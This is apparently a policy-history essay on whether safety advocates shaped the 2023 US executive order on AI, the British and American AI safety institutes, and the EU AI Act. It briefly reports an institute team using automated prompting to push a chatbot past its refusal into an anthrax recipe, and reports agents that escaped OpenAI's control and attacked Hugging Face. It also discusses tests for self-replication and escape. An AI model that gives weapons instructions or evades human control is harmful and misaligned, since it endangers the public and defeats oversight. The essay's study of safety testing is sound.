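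Matheny's testimony of 19 April, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), is much better evidence because it came more than six months before the signing. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order uses the same law to require reports on the same three things. He suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. If a 16-bit calculation counts as sixteen of these, that is about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, close to the figure in the order. Alstott said his own testimony built on RAND's earlier appearances, and gave Matheny's June testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), as an example.

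Using a Cold War production law to collect test results from software companies is an unusual idea, so the match is some evidence of influence, though not proof. White House lawyers looking for a way to compel companies without Congress would have had few laws to choose from, and might have found this one themselves. Matheny had also left the White House only ten months before, so he may have been saying in public what his former colleagues already thought. On balance, the reporting duty probably came from RAND or from people close to it. How far that counts as advocacy depends on whether one sees Matheny mainly as the head of a funded organisation or as a former official.

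### The order compared with the Blueprint

The Blueprint, which the same White House published a year before the order, is the closest example of what the order might have looked like without safety advocates.

| In the Blueprint | In the order |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Guidelines for testing AI, to be written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Protection from discrimination | Commitments on hiring, housing and health care |
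| Data privacy | Support for technology that protects personal data |
| Notice and explanation | Standards for labelling and detecting AI-generated content |
| A human alternative | Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, including human review of adverse decisions |
| Nothing comparable | Reports on the training, ownership and security of models above 10^26 operations |
| Nothing comparable | Results of tests for help with biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication |
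| Nothing comparable | Studies of AI and biological weapons, and screening of gene synthesis orders |
| Nothing comparable | Reports on large computing clusters and on foreign customers training large models |

The first five rows are what a reader of the Blueprint would have expected, with some adjustment because fakes had become a bigger worry by then. The last four are a different kind of policy. The Blueprint had also called for testing before use, but for systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. The new clauses apply to a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. They require the test results to go to the federal government, and they deal with weapons and loss of control.

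Some of this would probably have appeared without RAND, because the companies had already agreed to it. Under the July commitments, they were to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, use tools, control physical systems, or copy themselves. The Biden administration's October order required developers to report test results for a very similar list, which also included "self-replication". Someone drafting the order in August could have written that clause by turning the companies' voluntary commitment into a requirement.

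But the companies' list also had earlier origins. A bank or a civil rights lawyer would not have been the first to worry that a model might copy itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, test whether the model could do this. So the clause on test results might well have survived without RAND, but most of it would probably not have existed without the safety community as a whole.

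The idea of gene synthesis screening predated the order, which told officials to build on existing government guidance. RAND's likely contribution was getting screening into an order about AI. The White House might otherwise have left it to health officials.

Comparing the order with the Blueprint is a seriously flawed test of the advocates' influence. The Blueprint came out before ChatGPT, so the differences between the two documents also reflect everything else that changed in that year. National security staff who saw GPT-4 might have thought of cyberattacks and pathogens without anyone at RAND telling them to. A fairer comparison would be with the order that the team behind the Blueprint would have written in autumn 2023.

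Nobody published such a draft, but there is some evidence of what it would have contained. The other two witnesses at the March hearing where Matheny proposed tracking hardware were Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, 2023). When the order came out, Venkatasubramanian told Boak and O'Brien that one of the government's hardest problems was law enforcement's use of AI, including face recognition and drones at the border. An order shaped by people like him would presumably have been stricter about police and immigration officers' use of AI than the one Biden signed, and would have included less about training runs.

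So the four new rows are best read as an upper limit on what safety advocates added. The reporting duty for models above a compute threshold seems the most likely to have depended on them. Without them, the order would probably have lacked it, though a White House that had just extracted promises from seven companies might have found another way to check on those companies. The watermarking, the protections for workers and the rules for federal agencies did not depend on safety advocates.

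This also fits how outsiders saw the order. At the CSIS event, Allen relayed a panellist's remark that the order and the Blueprint seemed to come from one administration and the 2024 national security memorandum on AI from another. Buchanan disagreed about the memorandum, but he too described the order as covering health care, hiring and housing, with "some national security, but not a ton". Anyone who has mainly read about section 4 could easily miss that safety advocates had nothing to do with much of the order.

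### What outlived the order

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Wake Up To Politics had warned the week Biden signed the order that a later president could reverse it. In April 2024, a RAND paper, which Cruz quoted in criticizing the think tank, also noted that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

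The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports, so companies were under the reporting duty for just under a year. The duty covered few models at first; Alstott had described its threshold of 10^26 operations as several times more than any system had used by then. Commerce proposed a regular reporting rule in September 2024 but didn't finish it before the administration ended. By November 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was describing AI companies' sharing of information with the federal government as voluntary, which it had also been in July 2023.

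Other parts were harder to undo. Buchanan said that agencies had completed every task in the order on time, and revoking the order didn't erase the guidelines and studies they had already written. The American safety institute, which the Commerce Department set up alongside the order, also survived, and the 10^26 threshold remains in California's law.

An executive order was easier to revoke than a law would have been, but Congress wasn't passing a law. The White House was choosing between a fragile policy and none, so it would be unfair to blame executive action for how soon the reporting duty ended. The duty might have lasted longer as a finished regulation, because a new administration has to go through a formal process to repeal one, but the Commerce Department would have had to move faster to finish it.

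It is less clear whether the safety advocates made the order more fragile. Cruz used RAND's role to claim that billionaires were writing policy. But he also attacked the order for "woke" safety standards and for policing speech, which relate more to the Blueprint's concerns than to training runs. Buchanan expected the Trump team to keep most of the security work and to disagree most about the use of AI in domestic agencies. An order based on the Blueprint alone would have consisted largely of the parts he expected them to reject, so it would hardly have been less fragile.

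## Would governments have founded AI safety institutes?

The American safety institute outlived the executive order that accompanied it, and Britain's institute has grown much larger. No government had a comparable institute at the start of 2023. In a white paper on AI that March, the British government promised not to "stifle innovation" and treated existential risk as grave but improbable. By November it had held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and founded an institute to look for dangers in the most powerful models.

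### Britain's change of mind

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The government publishes its white paper |
| April | It creates a Foundation Model Taskforce; the investor Ian Hogarth warns in the *Financial Times* of a race to "God-like AI" |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| June | Sunak announces a summit and a deal for early access to the companies' models, then appoints Hogarth to chair the taskforce |
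| September | The taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce and announces safety organisations as partners |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets, and the taskforce becomes the institute |

The taskforce began with a largely economic purpose. Sifted, a start-up news site, described the taskforce's subject as how foundation models could support the British economy. It started with £100 million, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*. By the summer, it was working mainly on safety.

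In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Tools and Weapons, Sunak credits one conversation for his decision to hold a summit. He recalls the three executives telling him that their technology was improving faster than even they had expected, and that governments needed to get ahead of the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next morning that they had to bring world leaders together. Some officials were nervous about organising a global summit on a new subject in six months.

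Other witnesses remember the meeting differently. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprises the executives by raising the risks himself. He asks why they signed the extinction statement, which had not been published at the time, and invites them to a summit that, by his own account, he hadn't yet thought of. Perhaps the executives had already signed the statement and Sunak knew, or perhaps the witnesses have merged two memories. Either way, the story is poor evidence that the statement changed his mind.

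The company heads are the best-documented cause of Britain's turn toward AI safety. Sunak now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, which gives him a reason to flatter the companies, but he was already citing their warnings about three weeks after the meeting, when he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

Some people in Downing Street had worried for longer. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) describes working there as one of the unconventional recruits of Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser. His team often talked to researchers at AI companies, and grew alarmed because the researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. So the team's concern didn't come from ChatGPT or, apparently, from campaigners.

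Phillips also co-wrote *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report published in June under the names of Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of Britain's two main parties. The report called for major changes to how government is organised to deal with AI, so Sunak was also under pressure from the political mainstream to do something substantial.

Sunak also had political reasons to want a summit. Britain had left the EU, which was close to finishing its AI Act, and British officials wanted something less "draconian", according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says* (Coulter, 2023). A former government adviser told the *Telegraph* that Sunak had fixed on AI as his legacy (Titcomb, *‘This is his climate change’*, 2023). Shabbir Merali, who had developed AI strategy at the Foreign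 Office, told the paper that it was a big opportunity for "global Britain". Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped organise the summit, later told ChinaTalk that Sunak believed there was only a short time to act, and that Britain was small and nimble enough to do so.

### Could other people have filled these roles?

Sunak was probably the hardest person to replace. He had spent part of his career in California, cared about the subject and was willing to overrule nervous officials. Another prime minister might have heard the same warning and just asked a minister to look into it. A Labour prime minister might have tried legislation first, since Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies making the most powerful models. But Labour has been in office for more than two years without passing such rules, so trying legislation first could easily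 have produced nothing.

The order of events makes Hogarth look less decisive. His essay came out before the May meeting and may well have reached Downing Street, but Sunak had announced both the summit and the access deal before he appointed Hogarth, who already agreed with him, as chairman. Hogarth was also an early investor in Anthropic rather than a campaigner in the usual sense. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that he sold his stake after joining the government.

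Hogarth probably did change how the taskforce spent its money. He put Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The team started with one researcher who had experience of frontier AI. Eighteen weeks later, its researchers had 150 years of such experience between them, according to a progress report quoted by OpenMined, a partner organisation. A chairman with more conventional business interests might have spent much of the £100 million on building a British model.

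Clifford says on his website that he led the design of the taskforce and the summit negotiations. He knew the heads of the leading laboratories, which must have helped, but he worked on the summit for only about three months and shared the job with a senior diplomat, Jonathan Black. Somebody else could probably have done it, though less smoothly.

The safety organisations appear in the record later. In July 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Downing Street advisers. By September the taskforce was working with six research organisations. Titcomb found that FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange whose founder supported effective altruism, had awarded grants to three of them, though one returned the money and another never received it. By then Sunak had been committed to the summit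 for months. Advocates may have had earlier conversations with officials that nobody has described, but the known dates suggest that their organisations did more to shape the project than to start it.

Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said in 2023 that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years, and that he wasn't sure they had become any better at it. He thought the world had changed instead. Advocates usually have reason to claim more credit than he did.

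Britain would therefore probably have held some kind of AI summit in 2023 or 2024 without the organisations' policy work. The May meeting could still have happened, since it needed only a receptive prime minister and three worried executives. It's harder to say whether the summit would have focused on safety or led to a permanent institute.

### Why test models?

The institute mainly evaluates AI models by giving them tasks and questions to find out what they can do and how easily their safeguards fail. The New York Times watched four of its staff try to get a chatbot to provide instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The staff report such weaknesses to the company that developed the model.

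Britain had other options. It already had an ethics body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to deal with problems such as bias, but the government disbanded the centre's advisory board in the same year. It also had a fund for ambitious research, ARIA, which Clifford chaired. A regulator would have contradicted the white paper, and Sunak says he was careful not to be too heavy-handed. Testing let a government that disliked regulation act on catastrophic risk. Sunak's politics are enough to explain that choice, and many advocates wanted more than testing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the campaign group PauseAI called the testing agreement reached at Bletchley a step in the right direction but thought it dangerous to rely on tests alone.

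The institute was also never likely to become a strict regulator, because it depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. The access deal that Sunak announced in June was vague. Officials first asked for the models' parameters, or weights, which were the companies' most valuable property, and the companies refused. TIME reports that the government dropped the request after finding it could run the tests it wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and that officials privately admitted they should never have asked. In return for accepting limited access, the government got a promise that the companies would not log its tests.

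Advocates had more influence on what the institute tests for. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before its release, mostly in-house but with some outside help, including the Alignment Research Center's test of whether the model could copy itself. Clifford started from this example when he explained the new policy to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly, but that a private company doesn't know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them, and that competition would make it harder to delay the next release for months. Both points are arguments for moving an existing practice into government.

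The paper that Downing Street's advisers heard about in July is a more specific link. Researchers from think tanks, universities and AI companies wrote it, and some of them say in Lawfare that it introduced the term "frontier" AI models for highly capable models that might have dangerous abilities. In September the government added "frontier" to the taskforce's name. Those researchers list four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on software, large-scale disinformation and evasion of human control. The institute later tested whether models could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, manipulate people or escape their creators' control.

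That is a close match, and the paper's authors had access to the right officials at the right time. But some of them were company employees, and the same list was circulating widely by then, including in the promises that American companies made to the White House that July. The government also used the advocates' description of the problem but chose its own remedy, passing over the paper's more demanding idea, which was to consider licensing the most powerful models.

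Parts of the list would surely have appeared without effective altruists, since GCHQ already knew about cyberattacks and governments had long worried about biological weapons. If security officials had designed the institute on their own, they would have been most likely to leave out the tests for whether a model could copy itself or escape control. When Clifford visited the Beijing Academy of AI before the summit, he was struck that his hosts divided up the risks much as a post on an effective altruist forum would, even including "autonomous replication". He didn't know whether one had led to the other.

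The safety community also supplied staff. The institute pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers gave up far larger salaries at AI companies. People who take such a pay cut usually care about AI safety already, and in 2023 many people who cared about it had come to it through the safety community. Ordinary civil servants could not have replaced these researchers, though they could run the organisation. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's first head of safety, had previously worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees (UK government, *Nate Burnikell*).

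Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks. The institute can therefore find dangers in a model but can't certify that it is safe.

### The American institute and the imitators

The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain, and in his closing speech at the summit Sunak presented the two institutes as a joint decision with Kamala Harris. The timing makes it unlikely that either country decided independently. Still, the executive order had already required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for testing AI, so the agency would have needed staff for that work whatever Britain did. Without the summit, they might have formed an ordinary office inside the agency, without the name or international role of a safety institute. The large gap between the two budgets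 suggests that the governments valued the idea very differently.

Elsewhere the evidence of imitation is stronger. The governments of Canada, Singapore and Japan welcomed the British institute when it opened, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, and all three later founded similar bodies, Japan within about three months. Australia opened a centre in 2026, after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, went there in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others.

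Worries about deepfakes and jobs may explain why Australia wanted a new body, but not why it wanted one like Britain's.

Few governments seem to have been preparing such a body on their own. In his talks with other countries, Clifford was most surprised by how unusual Britain was in building expertise inside the state. He named only the United States and China as obvious exceptions. Singapore may be another, since it had agreed to work with Britain on safety testing by the time the institute opened.

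If Britain had done nothing, perhaps two or three of the eleven countries that now have institutes would have had a government team testing advanced models by the end of 2024. The evidence is thin, but most of the institutes probably followed from one decision by the British government.

Even without the British decision, more of the institutes would exist by late 2026, because this year's events would have pushed governments to found them. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and held back its release for fear of cyberattacks, even the Trump administration began considering rules for vetting models, somewhat like the British approach. So the British decision probably brought forward the founding of most institutes by two or three years. When Mythos appeared, Britain had a trained team ready and published its findings six days after the announcement, which a government that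 started hiring in April could not have done.

### What kept them going

Sunak's defeat in the July 2024 general election showed that the institute did not depend on him. The new Labour government kept some of his team, and Clifford advised its prime minister, Keir Starmer, until the summer of 2025. In an interview with Elliott (2026), *Rishi Sunak On AI*, Sunak credits Starmer's government with carrying the work forward.

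In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The new name suited its close ties to the intelligence services, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. It received £240 million that year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) urged him to treat the institute as a source of bargaining power. It was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos, and a British AI-checking industry of more than 12,500 people had grown up around it.

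Burnham's government raised the institute's funding again in October. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, claimed this as a success, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes that it had requested more money for the institute. Companies have little to fear from a tester without legal powers, and they gain some credibility from its work. By then the institute had its own results and the support of ministers and industry, and advocates were only one group of supporters among several. Its scientists were also evaluating the latest generation of models in October, after working with the developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

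The American institute has had much more trouble. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has since renamed it again. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials have recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

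The centre still tests models, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. But its findings seem to have had little effect when the administration temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models in 2026. Transformer also found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American one.

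Leicht had recommended building institutes because they attracted little opposition. The American case only partly supports him. Nobody has abolished the centre, but a hostile administration could weaken it by dismissing its leaders and keeping its work private.

CAISI has defenders in industry, the Trump administration and Congress. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who questioned him, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously.

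Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that figure. At the hearing he argued that OpenAI's loss of control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, disclosed that week, made the centre's work more urgent. His argument relied on a new event, but the centre could benefit because officials had founded it nearly three years earlier.

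## Would the EU have regulated general-purpose AI models?

The EU was already writing an AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Drafts from before and after the release show what European officials planned to do about general-purpose models before most people had heard of them, and what changed afterwards.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position, then negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its drafts.

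| Date | Text | What developers of general-purpose AI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | Nothing specific to them |
| November 2021 | Council draft, Slovenia in the chair | Nothing, unless they sold the system for a use the law covered |
| May 2022 | Council draft, France in the chair | Meet many of the rules for high-risk AI, with an opt-out |
| November 2022 | Council's position | Meet some of those rules, after the Commission had adapted them |
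| 30 November 2022 | *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Find and reduce risks, check training data, document the model |
| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Nothing binding, only codes of conduct |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Document every model; also test the most powerful ones, reduce their risks and report incidents |

### The drafts from before ChatGPT

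The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk 2026) gives the example of software that screens job applicants, which would face strict duties, and a spam filter, which wouldn't. A model that can do both jobs doesn't fit this scheme. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo 2023) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET as saying that large language models "don't have an inherent use case".

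Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. He writes that the institute and others pointed out this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

Three months after that consultation, Slovenia put the first article on general-purpose AI into a Council draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under the article, selling a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements, and a company that built one into a high-risk product would be responsible for the result. Uuk calls this draft the "earliest hint" that the law had a gap, which is too favorable a description of a draft that spared developers. The institute's warning may have helped get the subject into the text, but the article did the opposite of what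 the institute wanted. Companies that make models had at least as much reason to ask for such an article.

France reversed the policy on 13 May 2022, six and a half months before ChatGPT's release. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), required the developer of any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document it, explain it to users, and make it accurate and secure. The developer also had to help other companies that built on the system and keep the documents for ten years.

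The French draft had two large exemptions, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for developers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. The second exemption required good faith, and it didn't apply if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Even with those conditions, a company could have avoided much of the regulation by wording its instructions carefully.

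### What the institute and the companies asked for

The Future of Life Institute published its own draft articles the same month, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The table compares the institute's main requests with the French draft and with a negotiating text of 6 December 2023, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

| The institute's request | French draft, May 2022 | Negotiating text, December 2023 |
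|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Only if it might have a high-risk use, with an opt-out | Yes, with lighter duties for open-source models |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes | Cybersecurity, for the most powerful models |
| Assess foreseeable misuse | Developers must act on misuse they learn about | Assess and reduce serious risks, for the most powerful models |
| Give safety information to companies that build on the system | Yes | Yes |
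| Outside assessment before release | No, developers check themselves | No |

The French draft contained much of what the institute wanted, but probably not because of the institute. The institute's paper says that the French were still considering where the article should go and that many member states had commented on the Slovenian version. The paper and the French draft give the same list of examples in their definitions of general-purpose AI, from image and speech recognition to translation. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the same list from the Slovenian draft, so the institute and the French officials apparently both took it from there. The French definition leaves out the institute's own addition, that such systems have "intended and unintended" purposes.

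The paper argues that European start-ups would struggle to make an American company's model comply with the law, a point it credits to ALLAI, a group concerned with responsible AI. Its examples of harm include anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It doesn't mention extinction. Civil rights groups and small businesses could have made the same case, and some did.

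The companies wanted responsibility to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. Google told the Commission in the summer of 2022 that general-purpose systems were "purpose neutral", according to Perrigo. *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, by the software industry's lobby group BSA, called the French draft a "fundamental departure" from the original law. In November, Microsoft and others wrote that the law needed no section on general-purpose AI at all. The American government supported the companies in an unofficial paper, according to *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (Wang 王, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University.

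The companies got a postponement. By late September the Czech Republic, which had taken over as chair of the Council, had replaced the direct duties with a promise that the Commission would work out the details within 18 months of the law taking effect. The Council kept this change in its final position.

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the position was agreed on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. Many accounts place it after the release, including *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It dates the position to "just after the launch". The Council of the EU did announce the formal adoption on 6 December, six days after the release, but the text hadn't been rewritten in between to deal with ChatGPT. The position is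 therefore good evidence that, without ChatGPT, European governments would have regulated these models in principle and left the difficult parts for later.

### Parliament's turn

Members of the European Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since at least the summer of 2022, but they hadn't settled anything. In December the leading members set the subject aside to deal with separately, according to Wang.

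In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating AI that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have included ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". But a year earlier the Future of Life Institute had cited him as a supporter of covering general-purpose AI by default.

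Lobbying peaked that month. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings about AI between lobbyists and members of Parliament, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 277 such meetings that members registered in 2023, up to mid-October, two-thirds were with industry and about a tenth with civil society. These figures don't cover what was said, and a meeting with a sympathetic campaigner may matter more than several with Google. But advocates of every kind had much less access than the companies.

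The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, published an open letter in April against exempting general-purpose AI. More than 50 institutions and experts signed. One of them, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, told Perrigo that an exemption would spare the companies "at the heart of the AI industry" from scrutiny. She objected that a few firms make the important choices about how models work, but smaller firms would have to answer for those choices.

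Advocates worried about catastrophe and advocates worried about discrimination had competed for attention in Washington. In Brussels the two groups disagreed about which dangers mattered, but both wanted binding duties for the companies that make the models. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that talk of existential risk distracted from present harms and gave technology companies easy access to politicians, but it also wanted strict rules for those companies. Without the safety organisations, other advocates would still have urged Parliament to regulate models.

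The other advocates seem to have had more influence on Parliament's text of June 2023. The text introduced a category of "foundation models", a term from Stanford University for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It required developers to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It did not list weapons or loss of control among these risks. It also required developers of models that generate text or images to disclose that the content came from AI and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

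It's hard to say whether this text was strict. Wang treats it as the high point of European ambition, since Parliament had removed the French opt-out and added new duties. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the lobbyists had already succeeded, because Parliament had given up the idea of calling all general-purpose AI high-risk. Both are right, since Wang is comparing the text with the Council's position and Corporate Europe Observatory is comparing it with what Parliament's leaders had considered in March. The coming rules were strict enough for Sam Altman to say in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he withdrew the threat two days later.

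### The revolt of November 2023

By October the negotiators were discussing an additional category of "very capable" models, whose developers would need regular checks by outside experts. Microsoft supported focusing on the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the idea, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

The most serious opposition came from governments. At a Council meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks. Ten days later the three countries proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", short descriptions of what a model can do. For a few weeks the entire AI Act could have failed.

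The sides reached a deal on 8 December after what Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe as a 36-hour marathon. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Only the copyright policy and the summary apply to open-source models, unless they are among the most powerful. Most of the big requests made against the rules had failed by then, but not all:

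| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft and others, 2022 | Refused |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy | Refused, though developers can follow a code to show that they comply |
| No disclosure about copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta | Refused |
| No compulsory outside experts | Microsoft | Granted |
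| The heaviest duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft and the French start-up Mistral | Granted |

Leicht says European safety advocates helped rescue the AI Act, which was most at risk during these weeks. The record of the negotiations doesn't show that the advocates changed any particular vote or government's position. Parliament had its own reasons to hold out, because it had made rules for these models a main part of its position.

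### Systemic risk and the number 10^25

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term the EU had already used in its law on large online platforms. In the negotiating text of 6 December, a model belongs in this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

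Several parties could claim some credit for this. Parliament singled out a group of models for special treatment in June, and the Council's negotiators added a higher level in October. That same month, according to Wang, Microsoft suggested using the amount of training computation to identify the most advanced models. Uuk helped shape the systemic-risk provisions, according to his biography. That may well be true, but the biography doesn't specify which clauses he influenced.

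The number has a clearer history. The Commission's first proposal, on 20 November, set the threshold at 10^26, the figure Biden had used in his executive order three weeks earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if the Commission had arrived at it alone. By 6 December the number had fallen to 10^25. (Wang mistakes the threshold for a speed, when it is a total.)

The Commission's first threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing systems if RAND's Alstott was right about how far beyond them it was. The lower threshold that replaced it covered GPT-4 and, according to Wang, nothing else at the time. Nobody has explained publicly who asked for the change.

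The description of systemic risk also came partly from abroad. The negotiating text cites "international approaches" as the source for a list of risks that includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves or depart from human intentions. American companies had promised the White House in July to test for much the same dangers. The text also adds bias, disinformation and threats to democracy, which Parliament had been concerned about all along.

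Safety advocates therefore probably influenced the EU's rules most through US policy. If RAND or people close to it were behind the American threshold, they also influenced a European law. Without safety advocates, the EU would probably still have had a special category for powerful models, because Parliament wanted tougher rules for them and companies such as Microsoft wanted lighter rules for everyone else. But the EU might have defined the category by the number of users, and developers might not have had to consider self-replication.

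### Did small European companies weaken the rules?

Wang's thesis is a rare attempt to explain the negotiations by process tracing. American companies lobbied Parliament heavily in early 2023 and it responded with stricter rules, but by December the rules were weaker. Wang reasons that something other than the American companies' money must have made the difference, and he thinks it was two young European firms, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

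He considers three ways in which they could have succeeded where Google failed:

- They had access to their own governments that the Americans lacked. Wang finds good support for this. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting. Mistral's lobbyist and shareholder, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister.
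- They used different arguments or tactics. Wang rejects this. Both the small firms and the large ones argued that the rules would make Europe less competitive, and both warned that they might be unable to operate there.
- Officials trusted them more because they were European. Wang thinks this is likely but admits that his evidence is indirect, since he didn't interview any of the officials.

The timing fits his account. Mistral was founded in the spring of 2023, and both companies began lobbying seriously that summer. In November their governments objected, taking a position close to the one the companies had been urging.

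His claim about exclusive access is his weakest point. He found few records of American companies lobbying national governments over the Act. Yet Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents from the Swedish government showing that Google and Microsoft had sent member states several position papers, and that Meta had sent them a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The American companies were making similar requests to some of the same governments, so it's hard to know what would have happened if only the start-ups had asked. France also had its own reasons to want a national AI champion, and Mistral may have benefited from a policy that President Macron's government would have followed anyway.

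The thesis also measures the weakening from Parliament's text, the strictest version proposed. The final deal was stronger in important ways than the Council's 2022 position, because it put the duties in the law itself and companies couldn't escape them by ruling out risky uses. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably helped reduce the burden on less powerful models, but they didn't get their governments' main demand, which was no binding rules for models at all.

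### The EU without ChatGPT

Drafts of the EU's AI Act included an article on general-purpose models a year before ChatGPT's release, and binding duties for them by May 2022, six months before it. The common claim that ChatGPT put these models on the EU's agenda is therefore wrong about the officials who were writing the law, although Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators.

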